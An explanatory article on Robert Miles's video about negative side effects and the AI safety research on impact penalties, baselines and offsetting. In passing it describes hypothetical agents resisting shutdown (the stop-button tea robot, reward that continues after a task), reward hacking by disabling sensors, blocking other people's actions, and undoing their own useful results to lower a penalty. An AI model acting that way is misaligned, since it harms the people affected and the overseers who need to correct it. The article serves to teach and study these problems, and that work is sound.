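# Robert Miles's video "Avoiding Negative Side Effects" (2017)

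## What is the video, and what problem does it explain?

"Avoiding Negative Side Effects" is a short YouTube video that Robert Miles published in 2017. It explains a kind of accident in which an AI system does the job its designers set but damages something they left out of its goal along the way. AI safety researchers call such damage a negative side effect. The video is the first in a series on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, and covers the first of the paper's five problems.

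### Miles and Computerphile

Miles is a science communicator who specialises in AI safety, the research field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm. By the time he appeared on *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's Clearer Thinking podcast, he was recording his own podcast summarising each week's research. He also helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute explain their work. In *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)*, the podcast host Soroush Pour says Miles first made videos for Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, and credits the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with first winning him over to AI safety.

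Computerphile released an episode with Miles called "AI Safety" on 3 February 2016, according to TheTVDB's *AI Safety* (2020), an entry in an online television database. The channel began a series with him on safety research on 28 February 2017. According to the summary in TheTVDB's *General AI Won't Want You To Fix its Code* (2020), Miles used the first episode to look for a more concrete example than his "Killer Stamp Collector", an imaginary machine that pursues stamps at the expense of everything else.

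The 2016 paper got its own episode on 16 June 2017, a nine-minute interview according to TheTVDB's listing, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety (Paper)* (2020). In the subtitles on VoiceTube, a site for people learning English, the interview soon turns to a robot that regular viewers already knew. Someone sends it to make a cup of tea, and it runs over a baby on the way. Miles generalises from this example, defining a negative side effect as anything unwanted that the machine does while doing what you asked.

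He also counts two of his older thought experiments, the stamp collector and the robot with a stop button, as examples of negative side effects, which stretches the term. In the stop-button story, as Miles retold it on Clearer Thinking, the owner sees the tea robot about to wreck something and runs to switch it off, but the robot prevents this because it can't deliver tea if it is off. The robot resists as a means to its goal, whereas it breaks a vase only because the vase is in its way. Amodei and colleagues mention shutdown briefly, as an interesting problem in its own right.

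Miles had to cover all five problems in nine minutes on Computerphile, but on his own channel he could devote a whole video to side effects. *Media channels*, a directory last updated in March 2026, lists his channel as the most popular in AI safety education.

### The paper behind the series

Three of the paper's six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. Olah (2016) announced the paper on 22 June 2016 in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He criticized most earlier discussion of AI risk as "very hypothetical and speculative" and called for grounding it in real machine learning research.

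The paper lists problems that its authors thought could already be studied with experiments, and suggests what those experiments might be. Much of the public debate at the time was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought that people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, and that these scenarios tended to lead to vague arguments. But they expected the problems in the paper to matter more as AI systems became more capable and took on more important work.

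Miles gave Computerphile's viewers much the same reason for reading the paper. Superintelligence may be important, he said in the interview on VoiceTube, but it is hard to do anything about it when nobody knows how such a system would work. He thought the paper's problems might be "doable in a year or two and some careful thought". He also warned that the paper covers only accidents, and that AI safety has plenty of other problems.

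An accident, in the paper's sense, is unintended harmful behaviour that comes from a badly designed machine learning system. An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent learns by trial and error. The results of its actions earn or lose points, and training makes behaviour that collects more points more frequent. The *objective function*, or reward function, is the formula that assigns the points, and anything it leaves out is worth zero. *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, a Simon Fraser University course note, gives the example of a vacuuming agent that loses 100 points for seeing dirt and gains 120 for cleaning it up, so it ends up 20 points ahead when it finds a patch of dirt and cleans it.

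Amodei and colleagues sort their five problems by where the design goes wrong, and illustrate each with the same imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Two of the problems, negative side effects and reward hacking, come from writing down the wrong objective function. The robot causes a negative side effect when it knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. In reward hacking, a system scores well by a trick that defeats the purpose. If the office robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it doesn't find any. The vacuuming agent can similarly avoid the 100-point loss by staring at a wall.

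Scalable oversight has a different cause. The designers can recognise good behaviour, but checking for it takes too much time and effort to do often. The cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and set aside a stray phone, but it cannot ask the staff about every object on the floor.

The remaining two problems can arise even when the objective function is right, because the agent has learned too little or has learned from the wrong data. Safe exploration concerns what the agent tries while learning. A robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift concerns changes in the agent's surroundings. For example, habits that were fine in an office can be dangerous on a factory floor.

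In the Computerphile interview, Miles keeps this order but leaves out the sorting by cause. His example of a robot running over a baby shows why the sorting is useful, because the same accident appears under two problems that need different fixes. Under side effects, the robot runs the baby over because nothing in its objective function concerns babies. Under safe exploration, the robot might run the baby over to find out what happens. An enormous penalty for hurting babies would fix the first problem, at least for babies, but a robot that learns only by trying things would still have to hurt a baby once to discover the penalty.

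### The parts of the series

Miles's series runs through the paper's problems in the paper's order, with some detours. Several of the parts appear in *Reward Hacking Reloaded Concrete Problems In Ai Safety Part 3 5*, a page on a site that collects video listings:

- Part 1, "Avoiding Negative Side Effects"
- Part 1.5, "Avoiding Positive Side Effects", a follow-up to part 1
- Part 3.5, "Reward Hacking Reloaded", with more reasons why reward hacking happens, among them Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target)
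- Part 4, "What Can We Do About Reward Hacking?", on three possible approaches
- Part 5, "Scalable Supervision", on why human overseers are not a sufficient answer
- Part 6, "Safe Exploration"

In part 6, Miles covers the fourth of the paper's five problems. The listing has no part on distributional shift, but it also lacks parts 2 and 3, so he may have made one that isn't listed.

### The box and the vase

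The standard example of a side effect comes from Amodei and colleagues. A designer wants a robot to move a box from one side of a room to the other, but a vase of water is in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the robot earns 100 points for delivering the box and loses one point for every second it takes, because the designer would like the job done quickly. The straight line takes 10 seconds and goes through the vase, for a score of 90. The way round takes 12 seconds, for a score of 88. A robot that maximises its score takes the straight line. It does so without any malfunction, because the score gives the vase no value and going round it would lose two points.

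The obvious fix is to penalise the robot for breaking the vase. If it loses 50 points, the straight route's score drops to 40 and the robot goes around the vase. But suppose the 12-second route scrapes the paint off a wall, and a route that touches nothing takes 13 seconds. These routes score 88 and 87, so the robot scrapes the wall. The designer can penalise that too, but then there will be some other side effect. Amodei and colleagues ask what happens if there are many different kinds of "vase", such as an electrical socket the robot could short out or walls it could damage. They doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption in advance.

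"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that an objective function which covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest. Indifference here is a property of the formula, not an attitude. If *x* stands for everything the objective function scores (where the box is, how long it took) and *y* for everything else in the room, the score is some function *f*(*x*), in which *y* does not appear. When one plan leads to (*x*₁, *y*₁) and another to (*x*₂, *y*₂), the agent picks the second if *f*(*x*₂) is even slightly greater than *f*(*x*₁), whatever the difference between *y*₁ and *y*₂. So a designer who leaves the vase out of the objective function has in effect given it a value of zero.

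The designer wrote "perform task X" but meant something closer to, in the paper's wording, "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". A human cleaner would assume those constraints without being told. Amodei and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research about how to tell a program what an action leaves unchanged without listing every fact that stays the same.

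A cleverer robot might well know that people dislike broken vases, but this doesn't affect its choices unless its objective function gives that dislike some weight. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classes side effects among the failures that persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More skill can make matters worse, because a skilled agent finds shortcuts that a clumsy one would miss. The paper also argues that side effects are likely to become more common as agents move into more complicated environments, with more things to break, and as they become more autonomous. A system that only makes recommendations to a person has limited room to do damage, while one that controls an industrial process can do harm before anybody can correct it.

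Miles makes a stronger version of the argument on Clearer Thinking, four years after the video. He uses the tea robot again, this time having it knock over a vase on a narrow plinth. (A few minutes later he drops the example, saying that he doesn't like it and that any specific example of what an advanced AI might do sounds silly to him.) He argues that because money, time, matter and energy are all limited, an agent can nearly always get a little more of one thing by giving up some of another, and a smarter agent can find more of these trade-offs. If an AI system's only goal is to maximise a company's bank balance, there is probably always something else in the world it could sacrifice to increase that balance. He thinks patching the goal does not help for long, because if the designer protects the 20 things that matter most to them, the 21st is "still fair game".

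Miles's claim is much stronger than the paper's. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that an agent "might" cause major disruption for a tiny advantage, while Miles thinks that truly maximising the bank balance is guaranteed to be disastrous. His conclusion follows for a perfect maximiser with unlimited options, but he concedes in the same conversation that nothing real behaves like one. How far the conclusion applies to actual systems depends on how close they come to this ideal and how much of the world they can reach. The box-moving robot example depends on neither condition, because the robot only has to be good enough at its task to find the shorter, straight path.

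### Why side effects tend to be harmful

An agent that ignores the vase won't necessarily do harm, since it could also, by luck, push a crooked picture straight. To show that changes to things we did not mention will usually be bad, the argument needs another premise, which Amodei and colleagues base on the current state of the world. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, such as by putting the vase on the table and wiring the sockets. A random change to such a place is more likely to be very bad than very good, so side effects should be negative on average.

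The premise seems right for an office or a home. It is weaker where the present state suits nobody, such as in a burning building or a ward full of sick people, because many changes there would be improvements. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore says only that the status quo "may reflect human preferences", and it grants that a side effect everyone likes is not a problem. The paper's real aim is to prevent harm to other people's interests, which economists call a negative externality, and it treats avoiding side effects as a stand-in for that.

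Amodei and colleagues prefer to look for a general remedy for side effects, because side effects resemble one another far more than tasks do. They also consider the alternative of leaving the problem to each system's designer, as part of getting the objective function right. A robot that paints and a robot that cleans have different goals, but neither should knock over the furniture, and even a system that controls a factory should avoid hitting much the same sort of object. If researchers could capture that shared part once, designers could reuse it across tasks. A safeguard that had worked on one task might also be easier to establish as safe on another.

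If most unrequested changes are for the worse, the simplest candidate solution is to penalize all change instead of listing every object, such as a vase, that the robot shouldn't disturb. A designer might do this with an impact penalty, a term that reduces the reward in proportion to how much the robot alters the world.

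## Can a robot be told to change as little as possible?

To write an impact penalty, a designer needs a way to measure how much the world has changed and a baseline to measure from, and neither is easy to find. Amodei and colleagues wanted the penalty to favour whichever way of doing the task disturbs the least, not to prevent every effect, since a robot that makes tea has to change something. They also suggest a variant that gives the robot a limited "budget" of impact. Sodhani (2018), a plain-language guide to their paper, explains why impact is hard to measure.

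Miles discussed the penalty, both baselines and their faults on the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2021, using his tea robot as the example. The paper's four other proposals, described at the end of this section, are not his.

### Measuring from the starting state

The simplest baseline is the world as it was before the robot acted. Write *s*₀ for that starting state, *s*ᵢ for the present state and *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) for the distance between them. The robot's score is then

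task reward − *λ* × *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀)

where *λ* is the price of one unit of change. A crude way to measure the distance is to count the objects that differ.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot earns 10 points for putting a cup of tea on a desk and loses 0.1 for every step it takes. One route takes 8 steps and breaks a vase, while another takes 10 steps and breaks nothing. With no impact penalty, the routes score 9.2 and 9.0, so the robot breaks the vase. Now add a penalty of 0.5 for each object the robot changes, including the tea, which wasn't on the desk before. The short route changes two objects and scores 8.2. The long route changes one and scores 8.5, so the robot goes around the vase even though nobody told it about vases.

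The penalty can also make the robot tidier. Miles points out that it gives the robot a reason to put the tea container back and close the cupboard, rather than leave the kitchen in a mess as it would without the penalty.

Some changes are unavoidable, such as the missing tea bag and the lower level of the milk. *Measuring and Avoiding Side Effects Using Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, 2018) excludes these by definition, since it counts a disruption as a side effect only if the task didn't require it. A simple penalty still counts them. Every way of making tea uses up a tea bag, so this doesn't affect which route the robot takes, but it does affect whether making tea is worthwhile at all.

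The starting-state baseline fails when anyone else is around. In Miles's example, the robot goes into the kitchen and finds a colleague making coffee. Her coffee wasn't there when the robot started, so it counts as a change, and the penalty is the same whoever caused it. With the numbers above, her coffee lowers the robot's score from 8.5 to 8.0. If the robot can stop her by getting in her way for two extra steps, it scores 8.3, so it blocks her. This is *interference*: the robot keeps its own penalty low by preventing changes that other people or nature would have caused. Amodei and colleagues warn that such an agent would resist even the natural evolution of its environment.

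A smaller penalty doesn't help here. Detouring around the vase and blocking the colleague each reduce the robot's reward by 0.2, so any penalty per change that is large enough to save the vase is also large enough to make the robot block her. If stopping her took 20 steps, the robot would leave her alone, but then whether she could make coffee would depend on how hard she was to stop.

Miles also considers what the robot should do after an accident, such as smashing a glass. It can't return the room to how it was, and the owner probably wants it to sweep up the pieces and put them in the bin. A penalty for distance from the starting state might not lead the robot to do that. Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, imagines it trying to reassemble the glass.

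### Measuring from what would have happened anyway

The usual answer to interference is to change the baseline, so that the robot compares the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, rather than with how it was. Amodei and colleagues describe this using a passive *policy*, π_null, under which the robot moves none of its motors. A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation. The penalty then depends on the difference between the future under the robot's actual policy and the future under π_null.

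Miles gives the same fix. The robot predicts that, without it, the vase would be whole and the colleague would have made her coffee as usual, so the coffee no longer counts as a change. Stopping her does count, because it removes a cup of coffee that would otherwise exist. With the 10-step route and the same prices as before, the scores are:

| What the robot does | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
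|---|---|---|
| Makes tea and leaves the colleague alone | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Makes tea and blocks the colleague | 8.3 | 7.8 |

The size of the penalty still matters. The careful route earns 9 points before any penalty, so if the penalty for each change is more than 9, making tea gives a negative score. Under the inaction baseline, the robot then does nothing and scores zero. Under the starting-state baseline, it makes no tea either, but it gives up 0.2 points to stop the colleague from making coffee.

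The inaction baseline assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, where suddenly stopping may be far from passive. Miles's example is a car travelling at 70 miles an hour on a motorway. If the driving system sends no signals, the car crashes, so the baseline is a world where the car has crashed. Driving safely leads to a very different world, and the system incurs a penalty for that difference.

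Amodei and colleagues suggest replacing the passive policy with one that designers know to be safe, even if it does the task poorly, and letting the robot improve from there. For a car, this might mean slowing down and pulling over. Miles agrees that the baseline has to be a "rigorously defined safe policy". But designers then have to work out what is safe for each kind of machine and situation, and the penalty was supposed to save them much of that work. In slides on her research, Krakovna (2019) still listed how to define inaction outside toy environments as an open question, and gave a car on a winding road as a hard case.

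### Undoing the good with the bad

The inaction baseline has another fault, which Amodei and colleagues do not mention. If the robot's task is to prevent something bad, the baseline is a world in which the bad thing happened. *Worrying about the Vase*, a blog post on side effects, quotes an example from Krakovna in which an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a change. Once the agent has collected its reward, it can reduce the penalty by breaking the vase.

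This is called *offsetting*. The agent undoes the useful result of a finished task so that the world matches the inaction baseline. The starting-state baseline doesn't cause it in this case, because the vase was whole at the start. So changing the baseline to stop interference may introduce a new problem.

Offsetting can happen with the tea too. Suppose the robot collects its 10 points on delivery, and the designer calculates the penalty from the state of the room at the end. The robot could make the tea, take the points, then spend two more steps pouring the tea away and putting the cup back. It would score 8.8, compared with 8.5 for leaving the tea on the desk. (Here the starting-state baseline gives the same result, since there was no tea at the start either.)

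The designer could fix this by awarding the 10 points only if the tea is still there at the end. That protects the outcome the reward is based on, but not the benefits that follow from it. *Worrying about the Vase* gives a much worse case, an agent that cures cancer and then kills an equal number of people to keep its impact low. If the agent is rewarded only for cures, the killings don't reduce its task reward, and they bring the number of deaths back to what it would have been without the cure.

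A distance measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. As the post also points out, it penalises an agent as much for saving a vase as for breaking one. Returning the milk to the fridge and pouring away the tea both lower the robot's penalty, because both bring the room closer to the baseline.

### What counts as a change?

Even with a good baseline, the penalty depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues use the example of a spinning fan, which changes constantly if the description records the angle of its blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on. If the angle is recorded and the baseline is the starting state, a robot might reduce its penalty by stopping the fan. Under the inaction baseline, a small draught from the robot's arm could leave the blades at a different angle from the predicted one, and the robot would be penalised for this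 harmless difference.

This problem doesn't show up in the tea example, which counts only the tea and the vase. Suppose the designer also counts the missing tea bag, the milk and the used kettle. The careful route now changes four things instead of one, and the robot stops making tea once the penalty per change exceeds 2.25 points, rather than 9. So with the same penalty per change, the robot might make tea or do nothing, depending on how many separate things the designer counts.

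Measuring impact at the level of physics doesn't help. *Worrying about the Vase* objects that if an agent measures impact by the distance between particles, random events elsewhere in the universe could dominate the result. Greenberg makes the related point on Clearer Thinking that moving a glass one foot along a table hardly matters, but moving a person's head one foot away from their body kills them.

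Miles concludes that human values determine which changes matter. If he sends a robot on errands with some money, he doesn't mind whether it brings back the same ten-pound note or another one. He would mind very much if it replaced an object of sentimental value, even with a physically identical one. He is therefore "not that enthusiastic" about impact penalties in general. He argues that if a system understood human values well enough to know which changes matter, designers could probably use that understanding for something cleverer than minimising change.

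Krakovna is more hopeful. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, she argues that low impact may be easier to capture than the whole of human values. Miles's examples don't rule this out, because although they show that a penalty needs some information about what people care about, it may need much less than a system would need to decide on its own what to do with the world. A designer could tell a robot to ignore blade angles and treat breakages as serious without deciding what makes a good life. The ten-pound note is a harder case, since a general rule about banknotes wouldn't account for the special value of one that somebody had framed.

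### Part 1.5: side effects that people want

In part 1.5 of the series, "Avoiding Positive Side Effects", Miles covers the opposite problem from the first video. He explained it on Clearer Thinking, again using tea as the example. Someone who asks for tea usually wants it because they are thirsty, a bit cold or in need of caffeine. If the objective function mentions only a cup of tea on the desk, then quenching their thirst is a side effect, and the penalty treats it like any other change. The robot would therefore score best by delivering the tea while keeping the person as thirsty, cold and tired as they would have been without it.

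In the example above, if the person's relief counts as one more changed object, the score for good tea falls from 8.5 to 8.0. If the robot took one extra step to spoil the tea, such as leaving the bag in far too long, the person wouldn't drink it and the robot would score 8.4.

The original problem was that the objective function gave no value to anything the designer left out. A robot with no impact penalty is indifferent to whether the tea quenches anyone's thirst, so this benefit usually happens by accident. With the penalty, the robot loses points for the same benefit and has a reason to prevent it. Miles therefore thinks the penalty makes it even more important to put everything you care about into the goal, although the penalty was meant to make such a list unnecessary.

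He still accepts the argument that most side effects are bad. But people request tasks because they expect good to come of them, so the effects of those tasks are not a random sample of changes. The penalty is therefore most likely to be misplaced when it applies to the consequences closest to the task.

A designer could try to exempt the intended benefits. This is easier than listing every possible harm, because the designer at least knows why they want the tea. It becomes difficult when the benefits are large and widespread. A cure for cancer would change pensions, hospitals and millions of families, and somebody would have to decide which of those changes the robot should allow. Miles objects that sorting good side effects from bad ones again requires understanding human values.

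### The paper's other proposals

Amodei and colleagues describe all their remedies as preliminary. Besides the penalty that a designer writes by hand, they suggest four others.

One approach is to learn the penalty by training on many tasks. The system would keep what it learns about side effects separate from what it learns about each task, so designers could reuse the first part. This might deal with the spinning fan, because nobody would have to write down which changes matter. But the system would need examples of good and bad outcomes, and it could learn the wrong penalty from them.

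Miles describes this danger when he discusses learned goals in general. In a well-known experiment, a program labelled a picture as a panda with about 60% confidence. After researchers added carefully chosen noise, too faint for a person to notice, it labelled the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence. A robot that looks for the plan with the lowest learned penalty might similarly find a harmful plan whose penalty is mistakenly low.

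A second proposal is to penalise the robot's ability to cause change, as well as the change itself. Amodei and colleagues would prefer a cleaning robot not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. To measure this ability they consider *empowerment*, which comes from information theory:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*A* stands for the agent's possible future actions and *S*′ for the state that follows. *I* is their mutual information, or how much you can learn about one by observing the other, measured in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, which rises if the agent is given a key.

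Researchers usually do the opposite and reward agents for having more empowerment. Agents trained this way learn to avoid walls and pick up keys. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes empowerment as a general guide for how robots should behave around people.

Empowerment has a serious fault as a penalty, because it measures how precisely an agent controls the world and not how much the control matters. Amodei and colleagues imagine a button that cuts off the power to a million houses. The agent can press it or not, so the button gives it at most one bit of empowerment. If a person writes down everything the agent does, and the agent chooses between two keys ten times, there are 1,024 possible notes, or ten bits. By this measure, the agent has ten times as much influence over a notepad as over the power supply. The penalty could also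 encourage the agent to destroy a vase, because that removes the option of breaking it later.

The third group of proposals involves other agents, including people. Since the real aim is to avoid harming anyone's interests, a robot could try to work out what those interests are. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and a machine work together towards the person's goals. This would let a robot make tea that quenches thirst. It is also close to what Miles hoped for in 2021, a system that doesn't need containing because it is trying to do what people want. But Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems were still a long way from a rich enough model of people.

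"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests a "reward autoencoder", which would train a robot to act so that an observer could easily infer its goal. Actions with many side effects might be harder to interpret, so the training would discourage them. This seems doubtful for the standard example, because an observer could still easily tell that a robot was making tea if it knocked over a vase on its way to the kettle.

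The last proposal is to make the robot uncertain about its reward function. Suppose it hasn't been told what an unfamiliar object is worth, and estimates an 80% chance that disturbing the object loses one point and a 20% chance that it gains one. Disturbing the object then loses 0.6 points on average, so the robot would accept a detour that loses 0.2. Unlike a plain distance, this allows for some changes being good, and the robot could revise its estimate as it learned more. But it still has to know what counts as a disturbance, and Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that this brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

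From part 3 on, Miles's series covers the paper's other problems, beginning with reward hacking. Part 5, on human supervision, is the closest to these proposals, because learning a penalty requires people to judge examples. Miles said on Clearer Thinking that if somebody has to follow a cleaning robot around and evaluate everything it does, you might as well pay that person to do the cleaning.

Amodei and colleagues suggested a first experiment for these ideas. Researchers would give an agent a simple goal, such as moving a block, and put many obstacles, such as vases, in its way without telling it to avoid them. They would rearrange the obstacles in every trial so that the agent couldn't memorise a safe route. If that worked, they could try real environments, and eventually test whether the same safeguard carried over to new tasks.

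## Has later research solved the problem?

Later research has only partly solved the problem. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers designed impact penalties that avoid some faults of the simple ones and tested them in small simulated worlds, but they did not find a baseline or a measure of change that works in general. Since then, people have begun using language models as agents that send email, write code and manage servers. These agents still damage things outside their tasks, sometimes after acknowledging that they might do harm.

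### Penalising lost options

A penalty that counts changed objects is the same for a moved chair as for a smashed vase. One way to distinguish them is to check whether the agent could still undo the change. The simplest version penalises the agent when it can't get back to the baseline state. But Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act. If an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, it receives the full penalty for the eggs, and breaking any number of vases after that adds nothing.

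Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, proposed *relative reachability* instead. It measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |*S*| possible states *x*. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements, and the vase is whole in six of them. A robot that breaks the vase can never reach those six again, so its penalty is 6/10. A "discounted" version also lowers *R* for each step needed to get from *s* to *x*, so even a reversible change adds a small penalty.

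This handles the spinning fan better than counting changes does. If the robot's arm causes a draught, the blades can still reach every angle, so in the simplest version the robot gets no penalty.

A later version of the paper combines this measure with the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced. At each step, the agent compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing for that one step, rather than since the beginning. Once a robot has rescued a vase, the baseline includes an intact vase, and the robot gains nothing by breaking it. To catch delayed effects, the agent also simulates how both worlds would develop if it then stayed idle. Otherwise a robot could put a vase on a moving conveyor belt without penalty, because the vase would still be whole one step later.

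Krakovna and colleagues tested their designs in gridworlds, where an agent moves from square to square. In one, a belt carries a vase towards an edge where it will break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Each episode lasts 20 steps, so the agent then has time to put the vase back. The researchers trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant a broken vase.

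An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With discounted relative reachability and the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent scored 0, because it rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt to offset the rescue. The penalty therefore caused the damage in this world, and using the stepwise baseline fixed the problem.

Two other gridworlds test for different faults. In one, the belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent should leave it alone. In the other, the agent has to push a box out of its way without wedging it in a corner. With discounted relative reachability, the results were:

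| Baseline | Vase | Sushi | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Stays safe | Agent takes it off the belt | Stays movable |
| Inaction | Agent puts it back to break | Customer eats it | Stays movable |
| Stepwise inaction | Stays safe | Customer eats it | Stays movable |

These results show that the faults are real and that a designer can remove them one at a time, but not that the method would work for a household robot. The researchers tuned the penalty's weight separately for each gridworld, using a score the agent couldn't see. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impossible in much larger environments. Krakovna said on AXRP that she had to change the layout of even the vase world, because in her first version the agent kept putting the vase back and rescuing it again for more points.

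### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner and his co-authors started from the fact that designers often correct a reward function after seeing its effects. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the equipment. They therefore wanted the agent to remain able to pursue the right goal, even before anyone has written that goal down.

*Attainable utility preservation* does this by giving the agent some extra goals and penalising any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward as

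*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*N*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*R* is the ordinary task reward, *N* is the number of extra goals and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect on goal *i* if it started with action *a* in state *s*. Suppose the agent could expect 10 points on one extra goal after doing nothing but only 4 after breaking a vase, and 6 points on another goal either way. The penalty for breaking the vase is then *λ* × (6 + 0)/2, or 3*λ*.

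The extra goals can be random, and five were enough in the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*. The paper's explanation is that very different goals depend on the same things, so an agent that wrecks an expensive machine gets worse at most of those goals.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from doing so. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also hinders desirable changes, which is close to Miles's complaint in part 1.5.

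The largest test used SafeLife, a game that *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced as a benchmark for research on side effects. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for jobs such as creating grey cells in marked places, but none for sparing the green cells, which it can easily destroy. The experimenters score side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent.

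Turner and colleagues used just one extra goal. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. The extra goal was to make that number large, although it had no particular meaning. The agent practised this goal for a million steps, then usually trained on the real task, with the penalty, for another 3.9 million. The table compares this agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

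| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty, for distance from the starting state, did better on side effects than attainable utility preservation in two of the three tasks where little changed by itself. But when yellow cells kept appearing, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. Attainable utility preservation is therefore most useful in a changing world, which is the more realistic case. However, the researchers tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained in, and when they made the penalty too heavy, the agent stopped moving.

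### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that the stepwise baseline has its own fault. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. One step later, the baseline includes the open door and the vase's predicted breakage, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. An agent shouldn't undo its own effects when that means breaking a vase it rescued, but here the owner wants it to close the door.

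The same paper offers a reason why side effects matter at all: somebody may want to use the room for something else later. It gives the agent a bonus for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. In a world without chance events, each future task contributes

*γ*^max(*n*, *n*′)

where *γ* is a number slightly below 1, *n* is the number of steps the agent would need to finish that task, and *n*′ is the number it would need if it had been idle until then. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, *n*′ is infinite and no task involving the sushi earns a bonus. The agent therefore has no reason to take the sushi away.

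In the gridworlds where the researchers could calculate the bonus exactly, the agent caused no side effects and didn't interfere. In the largest gridworld, a puzzle with three boxes, they had to estimate the bonus with a neural network, and the agent caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

This method again measures from the beginning, so it brings back offsetting. Krakovna's answer on AXRP was to reward the agent for as long as the vase stays whole. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that an agent which keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved.

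Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn what people care about from the state of the world. As Turner and colleagues summarise it, if a room contains intact vases, people must have gone out of their way to avoid them, so the agent should too. This directly uses the premise that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. However, the method needs a list of the features that might matter, and Krakovna and colleagues expected it to cause interference because it treats the starting state as the ideal.

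### Main safeguard or backup?

Lindner and colleagues also raise objections that a better baseline wouldn't resolve. One is that in chaotic systems such as the weather, any movement eventually changes almost everything. A heavy penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a light one may still let it do serious damage. The problem gets worse as agents become better at prediction, because they foresee more of the changes they will cause.

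Another objection imagines a chemical plant choosing between two reactions. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that one produces 10 kilograms of toxic waste and the other 50 kilograms of oxygen. If the penalty rises with the mass released, the system picks the toxic reaction. Making the penalty larger or smaller won't help, because the designer chose the wrong thing to measure.

Even choosing the penalty's weight is risky, because the range of weights that are both safe and useful may be narrow. The usual advice is to start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent does something useful, but a designer doing this could skip that range and reach an unsafe weight.

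Researchers disagree about how much designers should rely on low impact. Krakovna made the more ambitious case on AXRP, describing low impact as "minimalistic value alignment" that might prevent a catastrophe even if a system fails to do what people want. *Conservative Agency* argues more modestly that the penalty keeps mistakes small enough for designers to correct. Krakovna partly shared Miles's doubts, saying that a useful measure probably can't be neutral about values, but she thought a separate low-impact term might be easier for people to inspect.

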